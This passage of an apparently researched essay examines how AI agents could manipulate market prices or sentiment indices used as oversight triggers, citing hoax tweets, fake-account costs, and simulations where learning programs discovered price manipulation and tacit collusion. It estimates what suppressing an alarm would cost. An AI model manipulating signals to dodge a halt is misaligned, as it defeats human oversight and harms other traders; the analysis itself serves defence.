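Suppose 100 posts average −0.2 and each has one vote, so both indices stand at −0.2. Then someone adds a very positive post that gets 199 votes. The plain index barely moves, to −0.19, but the weighted index rises to 0.4. Kilian and Kleffmann's most elaborate index dampens this effect by using the logarithm of the votes, so a post with 199 votes counts about eight times as much as a post with one vote, instead of a hundred times.

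Some investors act on such scores automatically. Solactive's *BUZZ NextGen AI US Sentiment Leaders Index Guideline* (2017) describes an index that ranks large American companies each month by how positively and widely people discuss them online, selects the top 75, and caps each at 3% of the index. A fund worth about $103 million, according to ETF Research Center's *VanEck Social Sentiment ETF*, then buys those shares. The index provider screens out posts that look automated or deceptive, but VanEck's *BUZZ ETF* warns investors that this may not prevent manipulation.

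Other programs react much faster. According to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, a Thomson Reuters service was already scanning 50,000 news sources and 4 million social media sites in 2013. It could turn an article into code for trading programs in less than a thousandth of a second.

Even without manipulation, a sentiment index can be a poor alarm. Kilian and Kleffmann tested whether unusually high readings of their most elaborate index predicted an unusually large price rise the next day. Only 8 of 40 warnings (20%) were right for the cinema chain AMC, 3 of 32 (9%) for the retailer GameStop and 12 of 136 (9%) for Nokia. Random warnings would have been right 6–8% of the time, so only the AMC result was much better than chance. Some of the link between posts and prices also seemed to come from people reacting to earlier price changes.

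### What a false post costs

Traders cannot profit by correcting a sentiment score, because nobody can buy or sell one. People can reply to a false post, but nobody pays them to do so, and the post may still count towards the score. The author might lose their reputation, an account or a court case, but only if someone identifies them.

The cost criterion therefore needs a different measure of cost. An AI agent can write the posts for almost nothing, so a manipulator's main expense is accounts that the platform does not remove and the index does not filter out.

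Crude accounts are very cheap. In 2019 NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, paid €300 for 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers. Even if the comments had made up the whole bill, each would have cost less than 9 cents. Suppose an index averages 100,000 honest posts a day and stands at −0.2. Raising it to zero would take 20,000 fake posts a day with the highest possible score, +1. At less than 9 cents each, they would cost less than €1,800 a day.

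Over 30 days, that comes to less than €54,000. In the earlier audit market, an agent would lose about $12.8 million on average if traders corrected its false price every hour. Both examples are invented, and comments that could pass a good filter would cost more than 9 cents. But someone who manipulates sentiment by posting doesn't lose money to others each time the truth comes out, so keeping an alarm suppressed could cost much less. A longer dwell time also protects a sentiment trigger less than it protects a price trigger.

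### Two false reports that moved the stock market

At about 1:08 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013), in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*, report that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from about 1,578 to 1,563 by 1:10, a drop of almost 1% that erased $136 billion in market value. The index recovered within three minutes, as the Associated Press announced the hack. The Dow Jones index took until 1:18 to regain its losses.

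*Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) attributes the start of the selling to a program that looked for word combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" in trusted news sources. Traders thought stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level, may have made the drop worse.

A trigger set to fire on a 0.5% fall in the S&P 500 would have fired within minutes if it had no dwell time, but not if it required the fall to stay at 0.5% or more for ten minutes. The exchanges' circuit breakers for individual stocks, which required a 10% fall within five minutes, did not fire.

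A trigger based directly on the posts could have fired before prices moved, and the correction might not have reset it. A consultant told the Associated Press that many trading systems simply counted positive and negative words. Such a system could score a post saying there had been no explosions at the White House as more bad news.

The episode also exposes a gap in the cost criterion, because market depth overstates how safe a price is when traders act quickly on what they read. The market for large American shares is one of the deepest in the world, so moving it by 1% through trading alone would take an enormous amount of money. The hackers moved it that far with one post, because other people's programs did the selling.

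In the second, smaller case, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread from Facebook to Twitter on the morning of May 22, 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) reports that the S&P 500 fell about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. The index was up for the day again by 10:11, according to Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023). Kertscher, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, notes that the local fire department denied the report just before 10:30. By then, people online had pointed out signs that the picture was fake.

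It is less certain that the photograph caused this fall. Snopes, another fact-checking site, says only that it may have, and share prices often move by 0.3% for no obvious reason. A price trigger set at 0.5% would not have fired. But a trigger that counted alarming posts would have had nearly half an hour to fire before the official denial.

### A trading program that could also post

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a trading program raised its profit by about 50% by manipulating a trader that followed sentiment. The experiment comes from *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025).

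Byrd built a simulated exchange that replayed real orders for eight stocks and one fund on five days. A program learned to trade by trial and error, rewarded only for changes in its portfolio's value. It could also choose how positive or negative its next social media post should be, and a small language model wrote the post. Another trader read a sample of simulated posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Nobody told the learning program to mislead this trader or what its own actions meant.

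As a baseline, Byrd ran the same two traders together but did not let the learning program post. Each version ran 180 times. The table gives averages calculated from Byrd's results for the nine securities.

| Average daily result | Program could not post | Program could post |
|---|---|---|
| Learning program | $533 profit | $803 profit |
| Sentiment trader | $17 loss | $20 loss |

The learning program made $270 more when it could post, but the sentiment trader lost only about $2.50 more, so almost all the extra profit came from elsewhere in the simulated market. The program may have exploited price movements caused by the sentiment trader's orders, but the historical orders it traded against could not react as real traders would.

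The size of the effect is also uncertain. Results varied so much that the standard error of the $270 difference is roughly $200 if we treat every run as independent, and Byrd reports no significance test. Byrd also tested the program on the same hour of trading it had learned from. The experiment did not include a version that posted at random, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from steering the posts. The sentiment trader had no way to learn that some posts were unreliable. The experiment makes it plausible that a program could discover this kind of manipulation without instructions, but the 50% figure is a poor guide to what it would gain in a real market.

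Other tests suggest that language models that read the news can also be misled. In the *AutoRedTrader* test, Ren and colleagues fed fake financial news to a trading agent. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 27% changed its trade.

### How many fake accounts platforms catch

The NATO centre repeated its experiment between September and November 2025 on seven platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and X (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*). PPC Land reports that about €252 bought more than 100,000 fake interactions from over 30,000 accounts, or about 400 interactions per euro. After four weeks, most platforms had left the majority of the accounts and interactions in place. The Russian platform VKontakte removed the largest share of fake accounts, at 96%.

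*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of coordinated Chinese-language accounts on the Japanese-language part of X, seems to point the other way. X had suspended all of the accounts that mainly posted political claims and 91% of those that mainly posted illegal material. But these accounts used crude automation, and the researchers could study only the coordination they could detect. More convincing accounts might have escaped both the researchers and X.

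These accounts got most of their reactions from one another. That would be a failure if the goal were to persuade the public, but not necessarily if it were to move a sentiment index. Fake accounts that vote for each other's posts can raise a vote-weighted index even if no real person reads the posts.

AI makes convincing fake accounts easier to produce. According to the NATO centre's own summary in Small Wars Journal, AI-enabled bots now blend into real conversations. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that language models can easily avoid the surface signs of coordination that detectors look for, such as many accounts sharing the same content at the same time. There appears to be no reliable estimate of how much coordinated posting AI now writes.

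Detectors do much better with a whole account than with a single post. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a detector rates an AI-written text as more suspicious than a human-written one. Guessing would score 50%. On single posts from real Twitter accounts, existing detectors scored 54–62% and the paper's own detector scored 72%. With scores averaged across each account's posts, the paper's detector rated AI-run accounts as more suspicious than human ones 99% of the time, and about 97% of the time with only 20 posts per account.

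These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. The AI-run accounts in the test had revealed in their own posts that they were AI-run, and they predated AI writing of today's quality. In a separate test, one existing detector's score fell from 81% to 60% when the text came from a much larger language model. Needing 20 posts is also a problem for a fast trigger, which may have to act on an account's first post.

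Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against banning accounts automatically, because detectors sometimes misclassify people as bots. An index can be stricter than a platform, since leaving out some honest accounts does little harm if their opinions are typical. But leaving out everything that looks AI-written would exclude many real people. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analysed nearly a million recent LinkedIn posts and found far more signs of AI writing than in posts from 2012 to 2022. It also linked AI writing to greater engagement, so an index weighted by engagement might give such posts extra influence.

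### Whether badges, track records or prices help

Account verification would not have prevented the 2013 hoax, because the Associated Press account was genuine. *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023) reports that the fake photograph of 2023 spread partly through an account that carried Twitter's blue badge and falsely suggested a link to Bloomberg News. By then, anyone could pay for a badge. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation, thinks this change made it harder to know which accounts to trust.

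Stricter identity checks and a limit of one account per person would make it harder for an agent to get many accounts. But a rich agent could pay real people to post, and employees who want to report a problem at an AI developer might stay silent if they had to identify themselves.

An index can also give more weight to accounts with a good record, and the BUZZ index takes users' reliability and influence into account. This makes newly created accounts less useful to a manipulator, and a longer history gives detectors more posts to examine. But it also makes trusted accounts more valuable to steal. The programs that reacted in 2013 were apparently looking for news from trusted sources, which is why the hacked account was effective. A patient manipulator could also build a good record by posting accurately until a false post would be useful.

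Another remedy, used in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026), is to merge related news coverage before scoring it, so a story does not gain influence just because many outlets repeat it. Merging would also reduce the effect of a thousand accounts sharing one fake photograph. It would not help against a single false report from a trusted account, and it would discard useful information if a thousand people had independently noticed the same problem.

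Checking sentiment against prices may help, because prices cost money to move, but it helps less if prices follow sentiment. Suppose a sentiment index and a price each give a false alarm on 1% of days. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.01% of days. If the price follows half of the index's false alarms, both will be wrong on about 0.5% of days, or fifty times as often.

Shortly after 10:10 a.m. on April 7, 2025, accounts on X falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) traces the claim to an account with about 1,100 followers and a paid badge. The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in ten minutes. After the White House denied the report, the index lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends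 Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

NBC News reports that the television channel CNBC mentioned the claim at about 10:14 to explain why prices were rising. Reuters then published the claim, citing CNBC. A trigger that required a matching post, price movement and news report would have had all three, although the price and the news coverage seem to have followed the same false claim. NBC could not establish who started the claim, which may have come from a misunderstood television interview.

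A better check would use evidence that neither posts nor trades can change. In 2013 the false report never appeared on the Associated Press's own news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes. One trader on the New York Stock Exchange phoned a client who worked near the White House and could see that nothing had happened. Similarly, an overseer could respond to a bad sentiment score by inspecting an AI system's records, and halt the system only if the inspection found a problem. A false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary inspection. But this would not protect against a suppressed alarm, because a falsely reassuring score would not prompt an inspection.

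## What AI agents with capital add on each side

People carried out the thefts from lending programs and placed the large bets on Intrade and in MetaDAO's markets. AI agents could make this kind of trading more common, because a program can learn to move prices without being told to. They could also make it less effective, because other programs could watch for false prices at any hour and trade against them.

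### How much capital is enough

An agent is well capitalised if it can push a signal past a trigger's threshold and keep it there for the dwell time while other people trade against it. How much capital this takes depends on the market. An agent with $10,000 could dominate almost any of the Manifold markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment, where a 5-point push cost $2 or less. The same sum would raise the price in the $10 million trading pool by only about 0.2%.

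It is hard to say how much money AI agents control, because most public statements are about access or adoption. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) notes that Robinhood, a large American trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trading and card purchases. The announcement does not include how many customers have connected an agent or how much they let it spend.

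Studies of returns have a similar limit. Sheng and colleagues, cited by Galanis, found that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than other funds. But a fund can use AI for research while people decide every trade.

Better evidence would come from records that neither the agent nor its operator can change. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents on this basis, with the agent's own account at the bottom and records from exchanges, brokers or blockchains at the top. But a blockchain shows what a wallet holds, not whether a person or a program controls it. An exchange's count of automated trades would not single out AI agents either, because it would include simple programs that follow fixed rules.

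Responsibility for an agent is clearer. A Robinhood account belongs to the customer, so any agent that uses it has a known person behind it. Ren and colleagues report that the European Securities and Markets Authority holds investment firms fully responsible for the algorithms they use, including those they get from other companies. In the United States, bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the new version does not cover generative and agentic AI. Brokers must still keep trading records, which show what an agent ordered but not why.

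### Programs that learned to move prices

Before today's AI agents existed, researchers had shown that a program could learn to manipulate a price. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a market whose trades determined a benchmark, a number used to calculate payments on other contracts. One trader held such contracts outside the market. The others had no stake in the benchmark and followed simple rules with a large random element.

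Shearer and Rauterberg tried both simple rules and deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward, for the manipulator. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but more than made up for it through its outside contracts. Other traders lost on the whole, as would anyone holding the opposite side of those contracts. Here a program manipulated a market to profit outside it, which is the motive that makes an oversight trigger hard to protect.

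A program can also learn to manipulate prices without an outside motive. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) simulated an agent that had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could make money on average only through its own effect on the price. The agent had no information about how the price responded to trades and had to learn this from experience.

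Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a conventional method that knew the correct formula for the price but had to estimate the numbers in it from the same amount of data. The result depended on how much the price moved at random:

- **Calm market:** the conventional method did better, because it could estimate the numbers almost exactly.
- **Moderately volatile market:** the learning agent found profitable manipulation even with little data, and beat the conventional method.
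- **Very volatile market:** neither method could find profitable manipulation.

Random price movements therefore give some protection against an agent that is still learning how a market responds, but less against one that can learn in a calmer period and wait. They also make a trigger less accurate, so an overseer would not want to rely on them.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, by Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), describes a longer simulation with one large trader and 20,000 small ones that tended to buy after prices rose. A small neural network controlled the large trader. An evolutionary search tested many versions of the network over 2,000 trading days and favoured those that ended with the most money. The trained network drove the price up and down 8 to 11 times, although nobody had programmed a plan for doing so.

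The large trader gained 37.7% on average, or about 4% a year assuming 250 trading days per year. A manipulator who wanted only money might earn more elsewhere, but an agent that wanted to control a trigger could move the price and still make a modest profit, rather than losing money each time.

A simple network was enough. It had 530 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in large language models, and a version with 162 did almost as well in its best run. The designers did let the large trader trade with itself, which pushed the price up in the simulation. When they removed that effect, the network still produced the cycles and earned slightly more.

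The result depends heavily on how trades move the price. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the effect grows with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Small orders then have a large effect for their size, enough to overcome the market's tendency to return to normal. When the effect was proportional to the order's size, small orders were too weak to do this and the cycles disappeared.

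Many studies of real markets find that the effect of an order grows more slowly than the order's size, so the assumption is plausible. But even a proportional response would protect a market only against this kind of profitable cycle. An agent willing to lose money could still push the price.

Zhou and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of the market mathematically. In that version, lasting cycles began once the large trader's capital exceeded about 1.3%, measured against the shares available to trade. These cycles moved the price by only about 2%, but an error not much larger caused the mistaken sales on Aave.

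These simulations show what a program can learn when the market keeps responding in the same way. Real traders might notice a repeated pattern and bet against it, but the small traders in Zhou and colleagues' market followed a fixed rule. Tsaknaki and colleagues' market had no other traders, only a formula for the price. In a real market, an exchange might suspend the account, or a regulator might prosecute its owner. The simulations are good evidence that a reward for profit can lead a program to manipulate prices, but they don't measure how often it would succeed against people who respond.

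### Programs that learn to hold back

Traders can also make a price less reliable by trading too little on what they know. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that programs can learn to do this together without communicating.

One study extended Kyle's model, which Hanson and Oprea also used, and replaced the informed traders with learning programs. Each program was given the asset's value and chose how much to trade. It also received the previous period's price and asset value, but could not communicate with the other programs. If they all traded heavily, the price would move quickly towards the asset's value and leave little profit. They would earn more in total if they all traded less, but each could then increase its own profit by trading more than the others.

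When there was little random trading and the price tracked the asset's value only loosely, the programs learned to enforce restraint on one another. They traded cautiously while the price stayed near the level expected if all of them were doing so. If the price moved far from that level, they all traded aggressively for a time, which reduced profits for all of them. The threat of this discouraged each program from trading aggressively on its own.

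In markets with a lot of random trading, or where prices tracked value closely, the programs traded cautiously because of a learning error. Heavy trading produces large gains and large losses. After an unlucky loss, a program might abandon heavy trading and never learn that it was worthwhile. A lucky gain had no equivalent effect, because the program kept trading heavily until its luck averaged out. The programs therefore became more cautious, and because they all did, they all made higher profits. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

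Either way, prices became less informative and strayed further from the asset's value. Dou and colleagues present this as a qualitative result, so it does not establish how large the effect would be in a real market. Kyle's basic model gives a rough idea. On average, three competing informed traders move the price three-quarters of the way to the true value, while three that colluded perfectly would trade like a single trader and move it only halfway.

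Suppose a contract on an AI disaster opens at 5 cents, informed traders learn that it is worth 14 cents, and a trigger fires above 10 cents. With three competing traders, the price would rise to 11.75 cents on average and set off the trigger. If they colluded, the price would rise only to 9.5 cents and the trigger would not fire, even though nobody wanted to suppress it.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the programs had none. That distinction matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but the price is less informative to an overseer whatever we call the behaviour.

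A more important limitation is that every program in the experiment used the same simple algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps collusion but is not essential to it, and that real trading firms may build on similar AI models. In their theoretical analysis, it becomes harder to keep traders restrained through the threat of aggressive trading as the number of informed traders grows, so attracting more independent traders should make this kind of collusion harder.

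### Whether AI traders would correct false prices

The optimistic argument is that AI agents could make prices more informative in small markets like those where Rasooly and Rozzi's pushes lasted. Few people had a good reason to spend time on these markets, since researching an obscure question means giving up other work. An AI agent can run many copies at once, and its owner can have it trade in markets that people find dull. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, expects that AI could draw reasonably good information even from markets with $10 of trading.

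Earlier trading programs offer some support. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews evidence that fast algorithms reduced trading costs and tended to trade against temporary pricing errors. But they also worsened the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices, once it had begun. Galanis cites research by Weller, who found that algorithmic trading can discourage people from gathering new information. Correcting prices faster is little use if nobody has gathered the information needed to know what they should be.

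Galanis tested whether language models can combine what they know by trading. In each market, three AI traders received different clues and £1,000 apiece to trade with. Together, the clues revealed whether a contract would pay £1 or nothing. The traders took turns, so each could learn from how the others had moved the price. Galanis ran 3,500 markets with eight models, using puzzles at four levels of difficulty.

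In the two easier puzzles, the typical market gave the right answer a probability of almost 100%. This fell to 73% in the third puzzle and to chance level, 50%, in the hardest.

The hardest puzzle shows that correcting a price can require combining what different traders know. The contract pays if exactly two of three facts, A, B and C, are true. One trader knows whether B and C are true, another knows about A and C, and the last knows about A and B. All three facts are true, so the contract is worthless, but each trader knows only that two are true and cannot tell whether the third is.

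The trader who knows B and C therefore sets the price at 50 pence. Everyone can now infer that B and C are not both false, since the price would otherwise have gone to zero. If C were false, the trader who knows A and C would conclude that B must be true and would push the price to £1. That trader instead leaves the price at 50 pence, so the last trader should realise that C is true and push the price to zero. AI traders mostly failed to follow this reasoning, and Galanis notes that people struggle with similar puzzles.

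In April 2026, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better in the three easier puzzles but failed about as often in the hardest. They were less likely to produce a price that strongly favored the wrong answer and more likely to leave it near 50%. A price that strongly favors the wrong answer could suppress a real alarm, while one stuck near 50% would set off a trigger with a 10% threshold whatever the truth was. All three companies have since released stronger models, so newer AI traders may do better.

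Two of Galanis's other tests are relevant to manipulation. He started prices at 30%, 50% or 70%, and the starting price had no detectable effect on the final price on average, though it did affect it in the hardest puzzle. AI traders who can work out the answer seem able to ignore a false starting price. He also let markets run for three, six or nine rounds, and the extra rounds did not make prices more accurate. A longer dwell time may not help if the traders cannot work out what the price should be.

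But no trader in these markets had a reason to keep the price inaccurate, and all of them had the same budget. A closer test would give one trader ten times as much money as the others and a reward for keeping the price on the wrong side of a threshold.

### When AI traders follow one another

The contracts in Galanis's markets paid out soon, so traders who knew the answer could profit from it. But traders have less reason to trade truthfully when their reward depends on what others will believe.

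Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put 15 language models in a simulated market in *Machine Spirits*, where the price depended on six traders' forecasts. The price was the average forecast plus 3, all divided by 1.05. If everyone forecast 60, the price was 60, which was also the asset's true value. If five forecast 60 and one forecast 300, the price was about 98. Traders earned money for forecasting the price accurately, so one who knew the true value could still earn more by following the others' forecasts.

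With some advanced models, prices settled on the true value, as earlier, more reassuring studies had found. Others produced bubbles, with prices more than five times the true value. When Saxena and colleagues mixed different models, the same combination could produce a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in another. Some of the most advanced models began following trends when the other traders did, which could raise their profits while making the price less stable.

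In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found bubbles in a more realistic market, where 20 or more AI traders bought and sold shares. The traders expected recent price changes to continue, as people often do. Instructions that discouraged such habits made the bubbles smaller, and instructions that encouraged them made the bubbles larger. Ouyang and Sui see this as a tool for regulators. It also means anyone who can change the instructions of many trading agents could affect a price without spending much on trades.

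The design of Saxena and colleagues' market limits what we can conclude about price correction. Traders could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own, so one who thought the price was too high could do little to lower it after selling its own shares. The market also lacked a prediction market's final settlement, when traders who bet on false beliefs lose money. Bubbles therefore seem a greater danger for share prices and contracts on distant events than for a contract that settles next week.

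### Whether the correctors have enough money

Copies of an AI agent can attend to more things at once, but a thousand copies that share a $1,000 account still have only $1,000 to spend. The owner of one AI agent on Manifold estimated that its play-money winnings were worth about as much as it cost to run, roughly $10 a week, and reported that it had run out of money to bet.

However, correctors do not always need as much capital as the manipulator. The table shows two cases in the audit market described earlier, where a price above 10% halts an agent and the sponsor has set *b* at $100,000. In the first case the agent hides a real risk, and in the second a rival creates a false alarm.

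| | Suppressed alarm | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the evidence supports | 30% | 2% |
| Price after the push | 9% | 11% |
| Manipulator's capital per push | $120,400 | $9,600 |
| Corrector's capital per correction | $26,200 | $170,500 |
| Corrector's average profit | $17,800 | $6,000 |
| Chance that the corrector loses money | 70% | 2% |

The manipulator needs almost five times as much capital as the correctors to suppress the alarm, but only about an eighteenth of their capital to cause a false alarm. A market on an unlikely disaster therefore favours anyone who wants to exaggerate the danger, unless the correctors are much richer.

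Correctors also have to accept risk. If they restored the 30% price every hour for 30 days, they would spend about $18.9 million and make an average profit of $12.8 million. But there is a 70% chance that the audit would find nothing, in which case they would lose everything they spent. A firm with many unrelated bets could accept this. An AI agent with a fixed budget might stop well before the month ended, and the price would then stay false.

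Some critics question the need for a market once AI forecasts well, since an overseer could take the median probability from several AI systems. Nobody could move that number by trading. But a market can pay people who know something the AI systems do not, such as employees who have seen an agent fail, although AI correctors might mistake such an employee for a manipulator.

### Whether the correctors make the same mistakes

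A thousand AI traders are much less useful if they all rely on the same model. Suppose each trader's estimate of a risk is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and any two traders' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error in the average of *n* estimates is then 10 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With 100 traders and unrelated errors, the average is typically wrong by 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7.1 points, which is no better than the average of two independent traders. Adding more copies would not reduce the error below about 7 points.

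Using different models should lower the correlation, but Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets show that it does not guarantee a stable price. Different models may also read the same news. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which altering headlines on a single day reduced annual trading returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. If many correctors relied on one news source, deceiving them might cost a manipulator less than outspending them.

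The AI traders that correct prices can also change without the overseer's knowledge. Ren and colleagues point out that companies update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may not be the one now trading. An overseer who had measured how quickly they corrected a price would need to repeat the test after each major update.

Correctors may also treat a false price as evidence, as some traders do in Rasooly and Rozzi's model. A language model that sees the price before making its own estimate could make this mistake, and every copy of it might do so at once. Its owner could reduce this risk by having it estimate the probability first.

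### When many systems read one price

If 50 overseers all use the audit market's price, an agent pays for one push to influence 50 decisions, so its average loss of $17,800 per push comes to about $355 per decision.

Overseers might still choose the same price because it is the best known. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a public probability can coordinate behaviour because everyone knows others have seen it. He cites Clinton and Huang, who found that the most visible prediction market in the 2024 American election was the least accurate.

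He also compares two sudden rises in the price of a Polymarket contract on Donald Trump's victory. The price rose by about 11 cents after the June 2024 debate with Joe Biden, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it started. It rose by almost the same amount after the July assassination attempt on Trump, and that rise lasted. Systems that acted immediately would have treated the two events alike, acting on the debate price before it fell back.

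Nechepurenko writes about people and institutions, and he stresses that a public price changes behaviour only under certain conditions. The effect could be stronger among AI systems with fixed triggers, because they would react to a price without checking whether it made sense. If a price trigger halted many AI agents at once, it might also halt some of the traders that would have corrected the price. A false alarm that would have been brief could then last much longer. Nobody appears to have tested this, but an overseer could avoid the problem by ensuring that the trigger does not halt agents that trade in the market it monitors.

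### What is new about an AI manipulator

Rich people have long had many of the advantages that people attribute to AI agents. They can borrow money, accept losses to serve a purpose outside the market, and hire skilled traders. They can also be patient, as the Romney bettor on Intrade was. An AI agent can wait more cheaply, because it can watch thousands of markets at once for a quiet hour without paying anyone to do it.

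AI agents may change manipulation most by making it easier to run many accounts. A human manipulator needs accomplices or false identities, and accomplices can talk to the police. Copies of an AI agent lack a human accomplice's reasons to betray one another, and they can write posts to influence sentiment while they trade. They still have to get past an exchange's identity checks, so their advantage is greatest on blockchains, where anyone can open an account.

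Coordination could also become harder to prove. Investigators usually look for messages between conspirators, but Dou and colleagues' programs coordinated without any. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, and that coordination between agents can look just like innocent behaviour, even to someone who can read every message.

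Correctors can also use many copies of an AI to study markets at low cost. But a corrector will keep trading only if it expects a profit or finds a sponsor, while an agent trying to avoid a halt needs neither. Cheap AI therefore helps correctors most in markets that too few people were willing to study, and least in markets where correctors lacked money.

None of these studies describes a live case in which an AI agent moved a price or sentiment score to change an oversight decision. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say the threats they analyse, including agents secretly working together, are "not yet widely observed in practice". Ren and colleagues find that most evidence on herding and collusion among AI traders comes from simulations, and that few studies follow agents trading together in live markets.

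The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Hardly any overseer uses a market signal to control an AI system, so agents have had little to gain from moving one. Investigators might also fail to recognise a case. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision. They also cite a test of methods for diagnosing failed tasks that several AI agents had worked on together. The best method identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time, but found the decisive mistake only 14.2% of the time.

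## Safeguards placed around a trigger

An overseer who might miss manipulation can still limit the effects of a false reading. The trigger can require a second condition, act after a delay, release only a little at a time, suspend itself, or leave the final decision to a person. These safeguards don't make the signal harder to move, and most reduce one kind of failure while making another more likely.

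### Requiring a second condition

In *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger*, McDonald (2011) designed a CoCo that converts only when both the bank's share price and an index of financial companies are low. In his example, both start at 100, and a $1,000 bond becomes 20 shares if the share price falls below $50 while the index is below 90. By design, a bank that does badly while the rest of the industry does well gets no relief and can go bankrupt.

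If the share price alone triggered conversion, bondholders could profit from a false alarm. If the shares are really worth $51, a bondholder who briefly pushes the price down to $49 receives 20 shares, worth $1,020 once the price recovers. The second condition prevents this unless the index is already low or the bondholder can push down share prices across a whole industry. McDonald also considers giving bondholders 19 shares, so that they would lose money by forcing a conversion unless the shares were really worth more than $52.63.

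But a second condition makes a warranted conversion easier to block, because holding up either the share price or the index is enough. Bondholders might want to block it. If the share price has fallen to $20 by the time the index reaches 90, conversion gives them $400 of shares in place of a bond that may be days from paying $1,000. McDonald thinks a broad index would be hard to hold up even briefly, and suggests using its average over several days, which would delay conversion.

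The same trade-off exists even when no one manipulates the signals. Suppose each of two signals misses 10% of real dangers, and their errors are independent. A trigger that needs both signals misses 19% of dangers, while a trigger that needs only one misses 1%. An overseer most worried about missing a danger could therefore let either signal halt an AI system but require both before approving a system.

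The second condition must also be independent of the decision. McDonald describes a bank so large that its failure alone would bring the index down. If traders expect conversion to save the bank, the index stays up, so the bond never converts. An index of AI companies could fail the same way if one developer dominated it.

Banks had not adopted price triggers by 2015, but some lending programs now add a second condition to theirs. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a system called the Credible Layer, which lets a program such as Euler set rules that no transaction may break, for example that a healthy account cannot become open to a forced sale within a single transaction. The network simulates every transaction and drops any that would break a rule. This could protect against a false price that lasts for one transaction, but not one that a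 rich agent holds for longer.

### Waiting before acting

*Defending the Peg* (2026) recommends a time lock, which makes a program wait for a set period between approving a decision and carrying it out. Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital dollar, had no such wait after an emergency vote in April 2022. An attacker borrowed enough money to win the vote and carried out the proposal immediately. Elem and Talmon list the attack at $182 million.

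A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem and can cancel the decision in time. In March 2022 thieves took $625 million from Ronin, a system for moving money between blockchains, and nobody detected the theft for six days. A one-day time lock would have been too short for defenders that slow.

Waiting also does harm when the alarm is real. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) warns that when prices fall sharply, late price updates postpone forced sales and let bad debt build up. It argues that lenders can avoid this delay by using a trading pool's latest price, provided the pool's fees are high enough to make manipulation unprofitable. Such fees might stop a thief, but they would not stop an agent that is willing to lose money, and they also discourage the arbitrageurs who correct false prices.

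An overseer could halt a system immediately and apply the time lock only to approvals.

### Limiting how much one reading can release

The thieves at Mango, Moola and YieldBlox took everything those programs could lend, so a cap on each release directly reduces what an attacker can gain from a false reading. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026), a design for trading between blockchains, limits the bad debt in each settlement period to a fixed fraction of a total. At 10% of $50 million, it could lose at most $5 million in one period. It could still lose nearly everything over ten such periods, so it also halts when its financial health falls below a set level.

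Mango's false price lasted less than an hour, so if Mango had lent no more than $5 million a day against its own token, the theft would probably have ended near that figure instead of at $116 million. Honest borrowers would have faced the same limit, and a large borrower might have gone elsewhere.

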